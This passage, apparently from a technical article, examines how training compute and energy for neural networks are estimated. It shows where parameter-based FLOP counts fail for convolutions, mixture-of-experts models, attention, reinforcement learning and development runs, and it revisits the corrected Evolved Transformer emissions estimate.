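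- Direct feedback alignment sends the error at the output straight to each layer through a fixed random matrix.
- NoProp divides the network into blocks and uses backpropagation only within each block.

For each alternative, the authors chose a network that suited it and then trained the same network with backpropagation as well:

| Network chosen for | Trained with | Mean time per dataset (s) | Total FLOP (10^15) | Total energy (kWh) |
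|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct random target projection | Its own rule | 21.2 | 15.6 | 0.193 |
| | Backpropagation | 19.3 | 23.4 | 0.204 |
| Direct feedback alignment | Its own rule | 15.0 | 10.7 | 0.151 |
| | Backpropagation | 13.7 | 10.7 | 0.148 |
| NoProp | Its own rule | 500.0 | 4.74 | 3.963 |
| | Backpropagation | 337.8 | 4.74 | 4.957 |

Direct random target projection drops one of the three matrix products, which cut FLOP by exactly a third, as expected from the count. Kapš and colleagues describe the reduction in energy as proportional, but their table shows a reduction of only about 5%. Mean training time rose by 10%, which they attribute to PyTorch's highly optimised backward pass. The method was faster only on sequences longer than about 700 steps.

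Direct feedback alignment should avoid computing the same product, but it saved nothing here. The settings found by the search kept the convolutional layers at the start of the network frozen. Because nothing in or below these layers was trained, they needed only a forward pass under either rule. In the layers that were trained, the error vector was already so small that replacing it made no difference.

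With NoProp, the FLOP stayed the same while energy fell by 20% and training time rose by 48%.

Energy per FLOP varies even more between networks. When both were trained with backpropagation, the network chosen for NoProp took a fifth as many FLOP as the one chosen for direct random target projection but used 24 times as much energy, or about 120 times as much per FLOP. The factors for different training methods range only from 2 to 8, so choosing a different factor could not correct an error of that size.

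## Architectures in which parameters do not count operations

The first premise is that each parameter does one multiply-add per forward pass. In many networks a parameter does thousands of them, or none, and some multiply-adds involve no parameters at all. A more general formula covers all these cases:

forward FLOP = 2 × (parameters × uses per pass, summed over layers) + FLOP for products without parameters

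The usual 2N applies when the network uses every parameter exactly once and the last term is negligible. The factor of three for a full pass still mostly holds, because each use of a weight contributes separately to the gradients. An error in the forward count therefore produces the same proportional error in the count for the full pass.

### Convolution

Suppose a convolutional layer has F filters, each covering K × K pixels in C channels (a channel holds one number per pixel, such as the amount of red). The layer has K²CF weights. Its output has H × W positions, and each weight is used in one multiply-add at every position. The forward pass therefore takes 2K²CFHW FLOP, or 2HW per weight.

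A convolutional layer uses each weight at every position of its output map, so on a 56 by 56 map each weight takes 6,272 FLOP per image instead of 2. A layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels over 64 channels has 36,864 weights and takes 231 million FLOP per image at that map size. The 2N rule gives 73,728, which is too low by a factor of 3,136.

No single correction factor fixes this, because the maps usually shrink from layer to layer, so each weight is used fewer times. On a 7 × 7 map, each weight accounts for only 98 FLOP. If the number of channels has grown from 64 to 512 by then, a 3 × 3 layer has 2.4 million weights, 64 times as many as the early layer, but takes the same 231 million FLOP. A final classifier that connects 512 values to 1,000 classes has 14 times as many weights as the early layer but takes less than half a percent of its FLOP.

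The stride, the distance a filter moves between positions, affects how many operations a convolutional layer performs but not how many parameters it has. *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* tested this on a network with ten layers of 256 filters. As the stride rose from two to seven, the parameter count stayed constant while FLOP, running time and energy all fell. The experiment covered only forward passes.

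### Recurrent and layer-sharing networks

A recurrent network applies the same N weights at each step of a sequence, so the forward pass over T steps takes 2NT FLOP. An LSTM, a common recurrent design, has four sets of weights, so a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 4 × (512 + 512) × 512, or about 2.1 million, weights. The forward pass over a sequence of 100 tokens therefore takes 419 million FLOP. Counting one pass per sequence instead of one per token would underestimate this by a factor of 100.

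Counting tokens does not help when a network uses the same weights several times for one token. The Universal Transformer, for example, applies one block of layers repeatedly instead of stacking different blocks. If it applies the block r times, each token takes 2rN FLOP. A standard transformer block has 12d² parameters, where the width d is the number of values that represent each token. At width 1,024, the block has 12.6 million parameters, and applying it twelve times takes 302 million FLOP per token, while 2N gives 25 million. An ordinary transformer with twelve separate blocks also takes 302 million, but it has twelve times as many parameters, so 2N gives the correct count.

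Kaplan and colleagues found that recurrent transformers, which apply the same parameters in repeated rounds, performed slightly better than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters but used more computation per parameter. Sharing parameters saves little memory in training because, as Dehghani and colleagues point out, the computer still has to store the activations of every round for the backward pass.

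### Embedding tables

Estimates based on parameter counts overstate the computation in embedding tables. With a vocabulary of V tokens and width d, the table has Vd parameters, but Epoch AI counts a look-up as zero FLOP. The output table, which the model's last step uses to score every token, is the same size but takes 2Vd FLOP.

Some models use the same table for the input lookup and the output step. This table should be counted once, because the lookup requires no multiply-adds and the output step requires one per parameter. If the two tables are separate, the estimate should include only the output table.

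The difference is large in small models. One of Kaplan and colleagues' models had two layers of width 128 and a vocabulary of 50,257. Its layers had 0.39 million parameters and its embedding table had 6.4 million. With separate input and output tables, the 2N rule would give 26.5 million FLOP per token, nearly twice the 13.7 million that the layers and the output table take. In a very large model, the difference is small. The Korean language model described in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) has a vocabulary of 163,840 and a width of 7,168, so one table has 1.17 billion parameters, about 3.6% of the 33 billion that the model uses for each token.

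Matching two models by parameter count can make a comparison less fair. Dehghani and colleagues discuss ByT5, which reads text byte by byte and therefore needs hardly any embedding table. Its developers enlarged the other layers to make up for the lost parameters. Those layers require far more arithmetic per parameter than an embedding table, which requires almost none, so ByT5 was substantially slower than the comparison model of the same nominal size.

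Whether embedding parameters are counted also affects the recommended model size. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the best model size and amount of data for a given compute budget, using two-layer transformers. With embedding parameters included, model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate. Without them, the fitted exponents are 0.742 for parameters and 0.386 for data, so with ten times the compute, the best model has 5.5 times the parameters and is trained on 2.4 times the data.

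### Mixture of experts

Most of the largest open language models now leave the great majority of their parameters idle for any given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. If the router chooses k of E experts, then

active parameters = parameters outside the routed experts + (k/E) × parameters in the routed experts

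and training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token.

*Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives enough detail to check this for Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each expert has three 7,168 × 2,048 matrices, or 44 million parameters in total. With 384 experts in each of 60 layers, the experts hold about 1.01 trillion of the model's 1.04 trillion parameters. Each token uses eight chosen experts and one shared expert per layer, or 23.8 billion parameters across the 60 layers. Attention and the other parts bring the active total to 32.6 billion.

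Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, while counting all parameters gives 9.7 × 10^25, 32 times as much. At the illustrative 1.3 trillionths of a joule per FLOP used earlier, these come to 1.1 and 35 gigawatt-hours.

The lower figure is slightly too low because Moonshot saved memory by recomputing some steps during the backward pass, including the last of each expert's three matrix products. Recomputing that product alone adds 7–8% to the FLOP.

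The overcount is similarly large in other recent models. The figures for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, and those for DeepSeek-V3 come from the Kimi K2 report.

| Model | Total parameters (billion) | Active parameters (billion) | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 18 |
| A.X K2 | 688 | 33 | 21 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 27 |
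| Kimi K2 | 1,040 | 32.6 | 32 |

Because the ratio of active to total parameters varies, total parameters can also rank models in the wrong order. Kimi K2 has 55% more parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but 12% fewer active ones, so it uses fewer parameter operations per token. Total parameters can also mislead within one model family. A.X K2 has 256 experts, up from 192 in its predecessor, which increased the total but left the active count at 33 billion.

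Dense models can also have parameters that some tokens don't use. An encoder-decoder transformer processes the input text with one stack of layers and the output text with another. With L layers in each stack, it has about as many parameters as a single stack of 2L layers, but each token passes through only L layers. According to Dehghani and colleagues, it therefore needs about half as much computation as the single stack.

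### Attention

Attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it. In every layer, weight matrices turn each token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The usual count, 2N, includes these matrix multiplications. The layer then multiplies the token's query by the key of each earlier token to get a score, and adds up the earlier tokens' values in proportion to their scores. The count omits these two steps because they multiply activations by other activations and involve no parameters.

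At width d, each score takes d multiply-adds, or 2d FLOP, and adding each value takes another 2d. In a context of n tokens, a token has on average about n/2 tokens before it, so the two steps take 4d × n/2 = 2nd FLOP per layer. The layer's 12d² parameters take 24d² FLOP. The ratio is

attention term ÷ parameter term = 2nd ÷ 24d² = n ÷ 12d

and the number of layers cancels out. This reproduces the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, in which the forward pass takes 2N FLOP per token plus 2nd for every layer. The ratio is the same for a full pass, because each attention product has two inputs that both need gradients, and so its backward pass also costs twice as much as its forward pass.

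In a model of width 4,096 with a context of 4,096 tokens, attention adds about 8% to the 2N FLOP from the parameters. At 131,072 tokens, attention takes 2.7 times as many FLOP as the parameters do, so 2N is only 27% of the total.

Kaplan and colleagues dropped the attention term because, they said, it is relatively small when the model's width exceeds n/12, where n is the context length. That condition is too loose, since at a width of exactly n/12, attention takes as many FLOP as all the parameters. Dropping the term was justified because most of their models were much wider than n/12, which is 85 for their context of 1,024 tokens. The omitted term is about 5% of the parameter term for their model of width 1,600, but 67% for their two-layer model of width 128.

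*How To Scale Your Model* gives the ratio as n/8d, which is 12.5% instead of 8% in the first example and 4 instead of 2.7 in the second. The textbook assumes a larger feed-forward network, which brings each layer to 16d² parameters and lowers the ratio. But it also counts every pair of tokens, including pairs with later tokens that a language model must ignore, which doubles the attention term. Whether a chip actually computes the ignored pairs depends on the software.

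The context length in the formula should be the one used in training, which can be much shorter than the advertised one. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 mostly on sequences of 4,096 tokens, used 32,000-token sequences for only 60 billion tokens, and then extended the context length to 128,000 tokens with a separate technique. Using the advertised length would greatly overstate the training computation.

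At the full context window, attention accounts for most of the computation. The Kimi K2 report calculates that doubling the number of attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention) from 64 to 128 would raise the FLOP for running the model by 83% at a context of 128,000 tokens. Doubling the heads doubles attention's computation, so attention must already make up about 83% of the total. Moonshot kept 64 heads because using 128 reduced loss (prediction error) by only 0.5–1.2% in smaller training experiments.

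#### Image patches

In image transformers, the number of tokens and the attention term together affect the compute per image. Dehghani and colleagues compare versions of ViT-B that split the same image into patches of different sizes. Reducing the patch width from 32 pixels to 8 lowers the parameter count from 88.2 million to 86.5 million but raises the number of tokens per image from 50 to 785. With 2% fewer parameters, the model takes 17.8 times as many FLOP per image.

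Most of the increase comes from having 15.7 times as many tokens, which a token-based estimate would capture. Attention accounts for most of the remaining 13%. An estimate that counts one pass per image misses the whole increase and ranks the two versions in the wrong order. Increasing image resolution has a similar effect, since it produces more patches but barely changes the parameter count.

#### Linear and sparse attention

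In linear attention, the amount of arithmetic per token does not depend on context length, because the layer keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a key and a value for every earlier token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one version, Kimi Delta Attention. For each new token, the layer retrieves the value that the summary holds for the token's key, compares it with the new value and writes the difference back, while old information gradually fades. These steps still include arithmetic that uses no parameters.

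Developers usually combine such layers with full attention. Kimi K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 full ones, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports a median share of one full layer in four among seven models from 2026. In such a model, the context-dependent part of the attention term falls to a quarter but still grows in proportion to the context. For a dense model of width 4,096, the formula gives these ratios to the parameter term, leaving out the small fixed cost of the linear layers:

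| Context (tokens) | Full attention in every layer | Full attention in one layer in four |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 32,768 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 131,072 | 2.7 | 0.67 |
| 1,048,576 | 21 | 5.3 |

Sparse attention limits the number of earlier tokens that each token attends to. If a token attends to s of them, the ratio becomes 4sd ÷ 24d², or s/(6d), however long the context is. With s = 2,048 and d = 4,096, the ratio is 8%. Choosing which tokens to attend to takes additional work, which may grow with the context.

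Two models can therefore have the same total and active parameter counts but need different amounts of computation. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot produced by training K3 further, has the same 2.8 trillion total and roughly 104 billion active parameters as K3, so the 6ND formula gives both models the same result per token. However, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that Moonshot replaced some of the full-attention layers with sparse ones to reduce the computation needed for long contexts.

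### Rankings that depend on the measure

Dehghani and colleagues made the general argument in 2021. Researchers were reporting parameters, FLOP or speed as though these were interchangeable, and a design could look efficient simply because its authors had chosen the measure that favoured it. They called this the "efficiency misnomer". In their comparisons, the design that gave the better trade-off between quality and cost changed with the measure of cost:

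| Designs compared | Better by parameters | Better by FLOP | Better by speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer and ordinary transformer | Universal | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Switch Transformer (a mixture of experts) and ordinary transformer | Ordinary | Switch | Switch |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) and Swin (a transformer for images) | EfficientNet | EfficientNet | Swin |

The first two reversals follow from the formulas for shared and idle parameters. In the third, the ranking by parameters matches the ranking by FLOP but not the ranking by speed. EfficientNet came from an automated search designed to keep FLOP low, so it unsurprisingly does better on FLOP than on speed.

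The authors judged parameter count to be the most problematic of the three measures and recommended reporting all of them. They accepted that one measure may be enough for variants of a single model family, because most measures then rise and fall together. The A.X models show that total parameter count can be a poor measure even within one family.

They also warned against matching models by FLOP without further thought. In one published comparison, researchers shrank a baseline model to 20 million parameters to match the FLOP of a new design with 425 million, which left the baseline too small to perform well. This problem affects claims about quality more than energy estimates, which concern only how much work the training took.

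In small-scale experiments for Kimi K2, Moonshot kept the number of active experts fixed and varied the total. Models with 48 times as many experts as they activated reached the same loss with 1.69 times fewer training FLOP than models with 8 times as many. An estimate based on total parameters would have shown a large increase in computation instead.

Dehghani and colleagues measured speed rather than electricity use, so their results do not establish how much energy each design uses. They do show that a model with fewer parameters can run slower than one with more.

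### Counting layer by layer

For these architectures, the operations in each layer can be calculated from its dimensions and added up. As a shortcut, Epoch AI counts about two FLOP per connection in the forward pass, where a filter weight applied at 3,136 positions makes 3,136 connections. Under its current rules, set out in *Estimation*, Epoch AI counts only the active experts, assigns no FLOP to embedding look-ups and includes attention products. When enough information is available, it prefers counting operations to estimating from chip time, which usually requires a guess about utilisation.

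A small example from Epoch AI's older guide shows both the value of the method and its main danger. The network receives sequences of images, each 400 × 400 pixels with five channels. A convolutional layer applies 16 filters of 5 × 5 pixels with a stride of two, an LSTM with 256 outputs processes the result, and a small final layer produces ten outputs. The formulas in the guide's table give:

| Layer | Weights | Forward FLOP | FLOP per weight |
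|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 2,000 | 160 million per image | 80,000 |
| LSTM | 656 million | 1.31 billion per image | 2 |
| Final layer | 2,560 | 5,120 per sequence | 2 |

The total is 1.47 billion FLOP per image. But the guide's worked example gives 1.024 trillion FLOP for the convolution alone, which is 6,400 times too high, because it uses the size of the image instead of the size of the filter. This makes its figure for the whole training run, 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP, about 700 times too high. The crude 2N rule, with one pass per image, would have been only 11% too low, because nearly all the weights are in the LSTM. The same mistake appears in the convolution formula in *Estimation*.

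*How To Scale Your Model* has a smaller error of this kind. Its derivation gives six FLOP per token for each weight of the output matrix, but its closing table gives twelve. Comparing a count with 2N times the number of uses is a quick way to catch such errors.

A detailed count can be simple if the models are similar in shape. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) keeps the ratio of width to number of layers the same in all its models, so it can calculate total compute, including the part that depends on context length, from the number of non-embedding parameters. This keeps the convenience of a single measure of size and avoids the bias that leaving out embedding computation causes in small models.

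Outsiders often lack the information the method requires. For a mixture of experts, they need the number of active parameters as well as the total, and for long contexts they need the number of full-attention layers and the lengths of the training sequences. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* mentions a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, previewed in July 2026, whose developer had not disclosed its attention layout. Some networks also compute during training how many times to apply a layer to each token, so even a complete description of the architecture does not determine the number of operations.

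A correct operation count also doesn't determine how efficiently a chip can do the work. Dehghani and colleagues compared a narrow image transformer with 48 layers to a wider one with fewer layers. The two had similar parameter counts and FLOP, and the narrow one looked better by either measure. It was no longer clearly better when compared by speed, because a chip can do the operations within a wide layer in parallel but has to work through successive layers one after another. Mixture-of-experts models also gain less speed than expected from their FLOP, because routing takes time and scatters the tokens of a batch among many experts.

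## What counts as a pass

The total will be wrong if the number of passes is wrong, even if the operation count per pass is exact. The third premise, that the estimate includes every pass, is false when people count passes in the wrong unit or leave out runs that also used electricity.

### Images, tokens and batches

The number of passes has to be counted in the same unit of data as the cost of one pass. An estimate based on 2N FLOP per token needs the number of tokens, while a layer-by-layer count for a convolutional network needs the number of images.

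Suppose an image transformer trains on 1 million images for ten epochs, in batches of 1,000. For two of the versions of ViT-B that Dehghani and colleagues compared, the counts would be:

| Unit | 32-pixel patches | 8-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| Batches | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Images | 10 million | 10 million |
| Tokens | 500 million | 7.85 billion |

Multiplying 6N by the number of images would give a result 50 times too low for the large patches and 785 times too low for the small ones.

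The same mistake is possible with text. Epoch AI gives the usual formula as six times parameters times training examples times epochs, which holds for a language model only if "example" means a token. The original Transformer's 7.5 billion training tokens make only 375 million sequences if a sequence averages 20 tokens, as in Epoch AI's worked example.

Chips often process a batch as a rectangular block, so the software pads the shorter sequences with tokens that contain no text. If a batch has 64 sequences with an average of 40 tokens and a maximum of 100, the chip processes 6,400 tokens, of which only 2,560 are text. Counting only the text tokens would make the estimate 60% too low.

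Repeated epochs can lead to undercounting or overcounting passes. Four epochs over 100 billion tokens make 400 billion passes, so using the dataset size gives a quarter of the true number. But some developers publish the number of tokens processed, which already includes the repeats, so multiplying it by four would overcount. The number of steps times the batch size also includes the repeats.

### Which runs to include

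A published token count usually describes one uninterrupted run. A run that crashes resumes from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and repeats the steps taken since then. Validation, which tests the model on held-out data during training, adds forward passes, as do teacher models and models that write synthetic training data.

Failed runs and trial runs to choose settings consist mostly of full passes, often through smaller models.

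Whether to count passes from earlier experiments depends on what the estimate is for. Repeating a known training recipe requires only the final run, but creating the model also took electricity for the experiments that led to the recipe. A regulator may count a different set of passes.

Energy can also be counted twice when models share a training run. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The version with 32 billion parameters exists as a reasoning model, Think, and an instruction-following model, Instruct. Training their shared base took 1,515 MWh, and the separate training took 98 MWh for Think and 6 MWh for Instruct. Including the whole base in one model's total is reasonable, but adding the two models' totals gives 3,133 MWh for work that took 1,619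 MWh.

An outsider could also easily miss one of the runs in the base. For one stage, the institute trained the model twice on about 22 billion tokens, with different settings, and merged the results. Counting that dataset once would leave out half of that stage's training.

### How much development adds

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) examines the logs of a project to build LISA, a system that analyses the grammar of sentences. Training one model took 120 GPU-hours. The whole project ran 4,789 jobs over six months and used 239,942 GPU-hours, about 2,000 times as many.

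The ratio was much lower for the Allen Institute's earlier OLMo models. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, report 459 MWh for 813 development runs and 913 MWh for the final runs. Development therefore used half as much energy as the final runs and a third of the total, although *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* later cites this result as about half of total compute. The boundary between development and final runs is also debatable, because about 84 MWh of the "final" runs went to six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those as development would raise the ratio from 0.5 to 0.66.

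For Olmo 3, development took 82% of the GPU-hours, not counting synthetic data. The share was 68.5% for pretraining, the first and largest stage, and above 91% for every later stage. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase since the earlier models to the number of stages, because each one needs its own experiments. Generating synthetic data emitted 675 tonnes of CO₂, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final runs together. The final runs used 1,947 MWh out of about 12,300, so even a perfect estimate of them would cover less than a sixth of the electricity.

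The available figures for commercial developers measure spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. This includes $3 billion that press reports described as training and $2 billion for research. The research figure depends on Epoch AI's assumption about how OpenAI spread the cost over several years. The final runs of released models took about a tenth of the total. That share excludes "derisking runs", the experiments that prepare for a final run.

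Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, added two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they went public. The table compares all of these cases:

| Developer or project | Development ÷ final runs | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo models, 2025 accounting | 0.5 | Electricity |
| Olmo 3, without synthetic data | 4.6 | GPU-hours |
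| MiniMax | 3.4 | Spending |
| Z.ai | 7.1 | Spending |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.4 | Spending |
| LISA | 2,000 | GPU-hours |

These figures do not give a single correction factor. The spending ratios also cover basic research and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of debugging, failed jobs and waiting between runs. The same money therefore buys fewer FLOP in experiments, so the ratio in FLOP is probably lower than the ratio in dollars.

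### Reinforcement learning

Most of the passes so far have been full passes over existing data. In reinforcement learning, which many language models go through after pretraining, the model first generates the data. It produces several answers to a prompt, and a program or another model scores them. An update then makes the better answers more likely.

Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2N FLOP, and updating the model on that token takes a full pass, or about 6N. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, describe an intermediate step that computes the probability the model assigns to each token of the finished answer. If this step takes one more forward pass, the total is about 10N. A judge model that scores the answers adds its own forward passes.

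Leaving out the extra scoring steps, a run that generates G tokens and trains on T of them takes

reinforcement learning FLOP ≈ 2NG + 6NT.

G can be much larger than T because developers discard some answers. For instance, if all the answers to a prompt get the same score, comparing them gives the model nothing to learn. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters writes 100 million tokens and trains on 25 million of them. Generation takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP and the updates take 1.5 × 10^17, so counting only the updates would leave out more than half of the computation.

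Some systems avoid part of this waste. *APRIL* (2025) describes starting more answers than necessary, stopping when enough are complete, and continuing the unfinished ones in a later step. Other systems add passes that no token count includes. Sharma and colleagues tested one setup that updates the model while it is still writing answers, and then has to process the unfinished ones again with the new parameters.

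#### Energy in the Olmo 3 run

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports generation and updating separately for the 32-billion-parameter Think model. Dividing the energy of each by the number of tokens the model trained on gives:

| Stage | FLOP per token | kWh per million training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6N | 0.24 |
| Reinforcement learning, updates | 6N | 0.65 |
| Reinforcement learning, generation | 2N for each token generated | 4.6 |

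Reinforcement learning took 22 times as much energy per training token as pretraining. If the model had trained on every token it generated, the formula would predict only a third more energy per training token than for pretraining.

Generation would then account for a quarter of the FLOP in reinforcement learning, but it used 88% of the energy. Discarded answers could explain the whole difference only if the model had generated about 21 tokens for every one it trained on. Morrison and colleagues do not report the number of tokens generated, so the effect of discarding answers can't be separated from that of inefficient hardware use.

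Inefficient use certainly played a part. The chips that did the updates were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for answers, and drew 130 to 220 watts each, compared with about 600 watts for the chips that generated answers. The institute had already reduced the waste from answers of different lengths by using continuous batching, which starts a new answer as soon as another finishes. The institute estimated that 54% of the work would have been wasted without it.

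#### Why generation takes so long

A model generates an answer one token at a time, so generation allows less parallel work than an update, which processes whole answers at once. The speed of generation often depends on how fast the chip can read the parameters from memory. To account for this, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. Their appendix instead gives 1–10% for reinforcement learning, which shows how uncertain such conversions are.

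Long answers lower chip utilisation further. In the tasks that *RollPacker* (2025) examined, three quarters of the answers had at most about 1,100 tokens, but the longest had up to 16,000. Utilisation peaked near 80% and dropped to zero on each chip once it had finished its answers. *BatchGen* (2026) reports that the last few answers, each longer than 40,000 tokens, took 30–80% of generation time, during which at most one answer was in progress for every two GPUs.

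The share of running time spent on generation varies with the length of the answers. It averaged 65% in *SRT* (2026) in tests with a small model, and about 70% in RollPacker's tests. *History Rhymes* (2025) found 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more.

These are shares of time, and the shares of energy can differ because waiting chips draw less power. They still draw some, and Sharma and colleagues show how much of it is avoidable. They lowered the clock speed of H100 GPUs while training a language model with separate groups of chips for generation and updates. In the best case, GPU energy per training token fell by 28% and training slowed by only 0.4%, although the number of operations per token did not change. They measured energy per token rather than per update because answers vary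 in length, so two updates can involve very different amounts of work.

### The Evolved Transformer estimate

The best-known error in estimating training energy came from counting passes of the wrong size. In 2019, Google researchers published the Evolved Transformer, a Transformer variant they found through neural architecture search, an automated process that trains many candidate designs. The search covered 15,000 candidates and took a total of 979 million training steps. It would have taken 3.6 billion if more than 13,000 candidates had not been dropped early.

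The Google paper did not say how much energy this had taken, so Strubell and colleagues estimated it from the large version of the original Transformer, which had trained for 300,000 steps in 84 hours on eight P100 GPUs. At that speed, 979 million steps would take 274,120 hours on the same GPUs. They multiplied this by the machine's power and by 1.58, the average ratio of a data centre's total energy use to that of its computers, to account for cooling and other overheads. The result was 656 MWh. At the average emissions rate for US electricity, that is 284 tonnes of CO₂, about as much as five cars emit in their lifetimes, fuel included.

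Two years later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, corrected the estimate. They included the Google researchers who had run the search, so they knew its settings and could measure the power of the hardware. The number of steps was right, but the steps were much smaller than Strubell and colleagues had assumed:

- The search used the small version of the Transformer as its starting point, which made each step 2.3 times cheaper.
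- Each batch had 4,096 tokens instead of 32,768, which made each step another 8 times cheaper.

Together, these two errors made the estimate 18.7 times too high. The rest of the difference came from the hardware and the data centre. The search ran on TPU v2 chips, Google's own processors for neural networks, which did the same work with 3.3 times less energy than the P100s in the estimate. The data centre's overhead ratio was 1.10 instead of 1.58, which saved another factor of 1.4. The carbon intensity of the electricity was almost the same, so emissions and energy fell by similar factors:

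| Assumptions | Energy (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes of CO₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 656 | 284 |
| Correct search runs, same hardware and data centre | 35 | 15.2 |
| Correct search runs, actual hardware and data centre | 7.5 | 3.2 |

The total correction is a factor of 88, but only a factor of 18.7 comes from a counting error. The remaining factor of about 4.7 is the difference between the P100 GPUs that Strubell and colleagues said their estimate assumed and what Google actually used.

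There was a clue in their own table, which also listed the search as 32,623 hours on a single TPU v2. That figure was almost exactly right, because they had based it on the small model. They gave no energy for it because the chip's power draw was not public. Together, the two entries imply that one TPU v2 did the work of 67 P100s, whereas Patterson and colleagues' figures put it at 3.6.

Strubell and colleagues multiplied steps by time rather than tokens by parameters, but the same mistake would have inflated a parameter-based estimate. With the correct batch size and 64 million parameters per model, 6ND gives 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the search, about half the 2.9 × 10^21 that Patterson and colleagues calculated from the chips' measured speed. With the large model and the large batches, 6ND gives 4.1 × 10^22, about 14 times Patterson and colleagues' figure.

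Patterson and colleagues accept that the original estimate was hard to get right because the necessary details were scattered across several parts of the Google paper. They also object that the popular press mistook the emissions from the search for those from training a single model. Developers can reuse the result of a search. Patterson and colleagues estimate that using the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a Google chatbot, saved 48.5 tonnes of CO₂, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

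Some later researchers published their own figures so that nobody would have to reconstruct them. *Primer* (2021), which describes another architecture search at Google, reports 1,146 chip-days and about 2 tonnes of CO₂, scaled from the measurements for the Evolved Transformer. But the old estimate still appears in newer papers. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of emissions from machine learning, repeated the 284 tonnes and the comparison to five cars two years after the correction, and *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still compares the search to the lifetime emissions of several cars.

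## From operations to joules

The energy an operation uses depends on the chip, on the fraction of the chip's maximum speed that training reaches, and on the machines and cooling around it. The fourth premise instead treats every operation as using the same energy, so that an operation count can be converted into electricity in a single step.

### The energy formula

Suppose a training run takes C FLOP on chips with a peak speed of R FLOP/s each. At a utilisation of u, each chip completes R × u operations per second, and the run takes C ÷ (R × u) chip-seconds, however many chips share the work. Multiplying by the power per chip, P, gives the energy the computers use. Multiplying again by the data centre's overhead ratio, called power usage effectiveness (PUE), adds cooling and losses in power distribution:

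E = C × P × PUE ÷ (R × u)

The language model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. On A100 GPUs, which have a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, this takes 267 chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If each chip and its share of the host machine draw 600 watts, the computers use 160 kWh, and a PUE of 1.2 raises the total to 192 kWh.

All the terms except C combine into one number, 5.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP in this example. The fourth premise holds if this number is the same for every model being compared.

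C and u must use the same count of operations. Published utilisations often follow the formula in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), which counts 6N FLOP per token plus 12 × layers × width × context length for attention. This attention term includes pairs with later tokens, so it is twice the term derived earlier for language models. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses the same formula for a model with 7.5 billion parameters outside the embedding table and a context of 8,192 tokens. Attention makes up 22% of that model's count, so using the paper's utilisation with C = 6ND would make the energy estimate 22% too low.

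### Rated efficiency

Some formulas leave out most of these terms. *The Energy Cost of Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle in Communication Networks* calculates training energy as the FLOPs in three forward passes divided by the chip's peak FLOP/s per watt. For an A100, which draws up to 400 watts, this is equivalent to the 1.3 picojoules per FLOP used earlier.

The method is equivalent to using the energy formula with 100% utilisation, a PUE of 1 and no host machine. For the billion-parameter model, it gives 43 kWh instead of 192 kWh. Only the assumption that the chip draws its full rated power can raise the estimate, and it seldom offsets the others. The estimate is therefore usually too low, so it can support a claim that a run used at least a certain amount of energy, but not a claim that it used little.

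Rated efficiency reflects progress between chip generations. The H100, the A100's successor, has a rated peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and a maximum power of 700 watts, or 0.7 picojoules per FLOP, a little over half the A100's figure. Whether a real run gets the same improvement depends on utilisation.

The peak speed is easy to get wrong. NVIDIA advertises 360 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a cabinet of 72 GB200 GPUs, but that figure is for sparse matrices, which let the chip skip half the multiplications. For ordinary training, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* halves the figure, which gives 2,500 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. Combining the advertised figure with a utilisation calculated from the halved one would halve the energy estimate.

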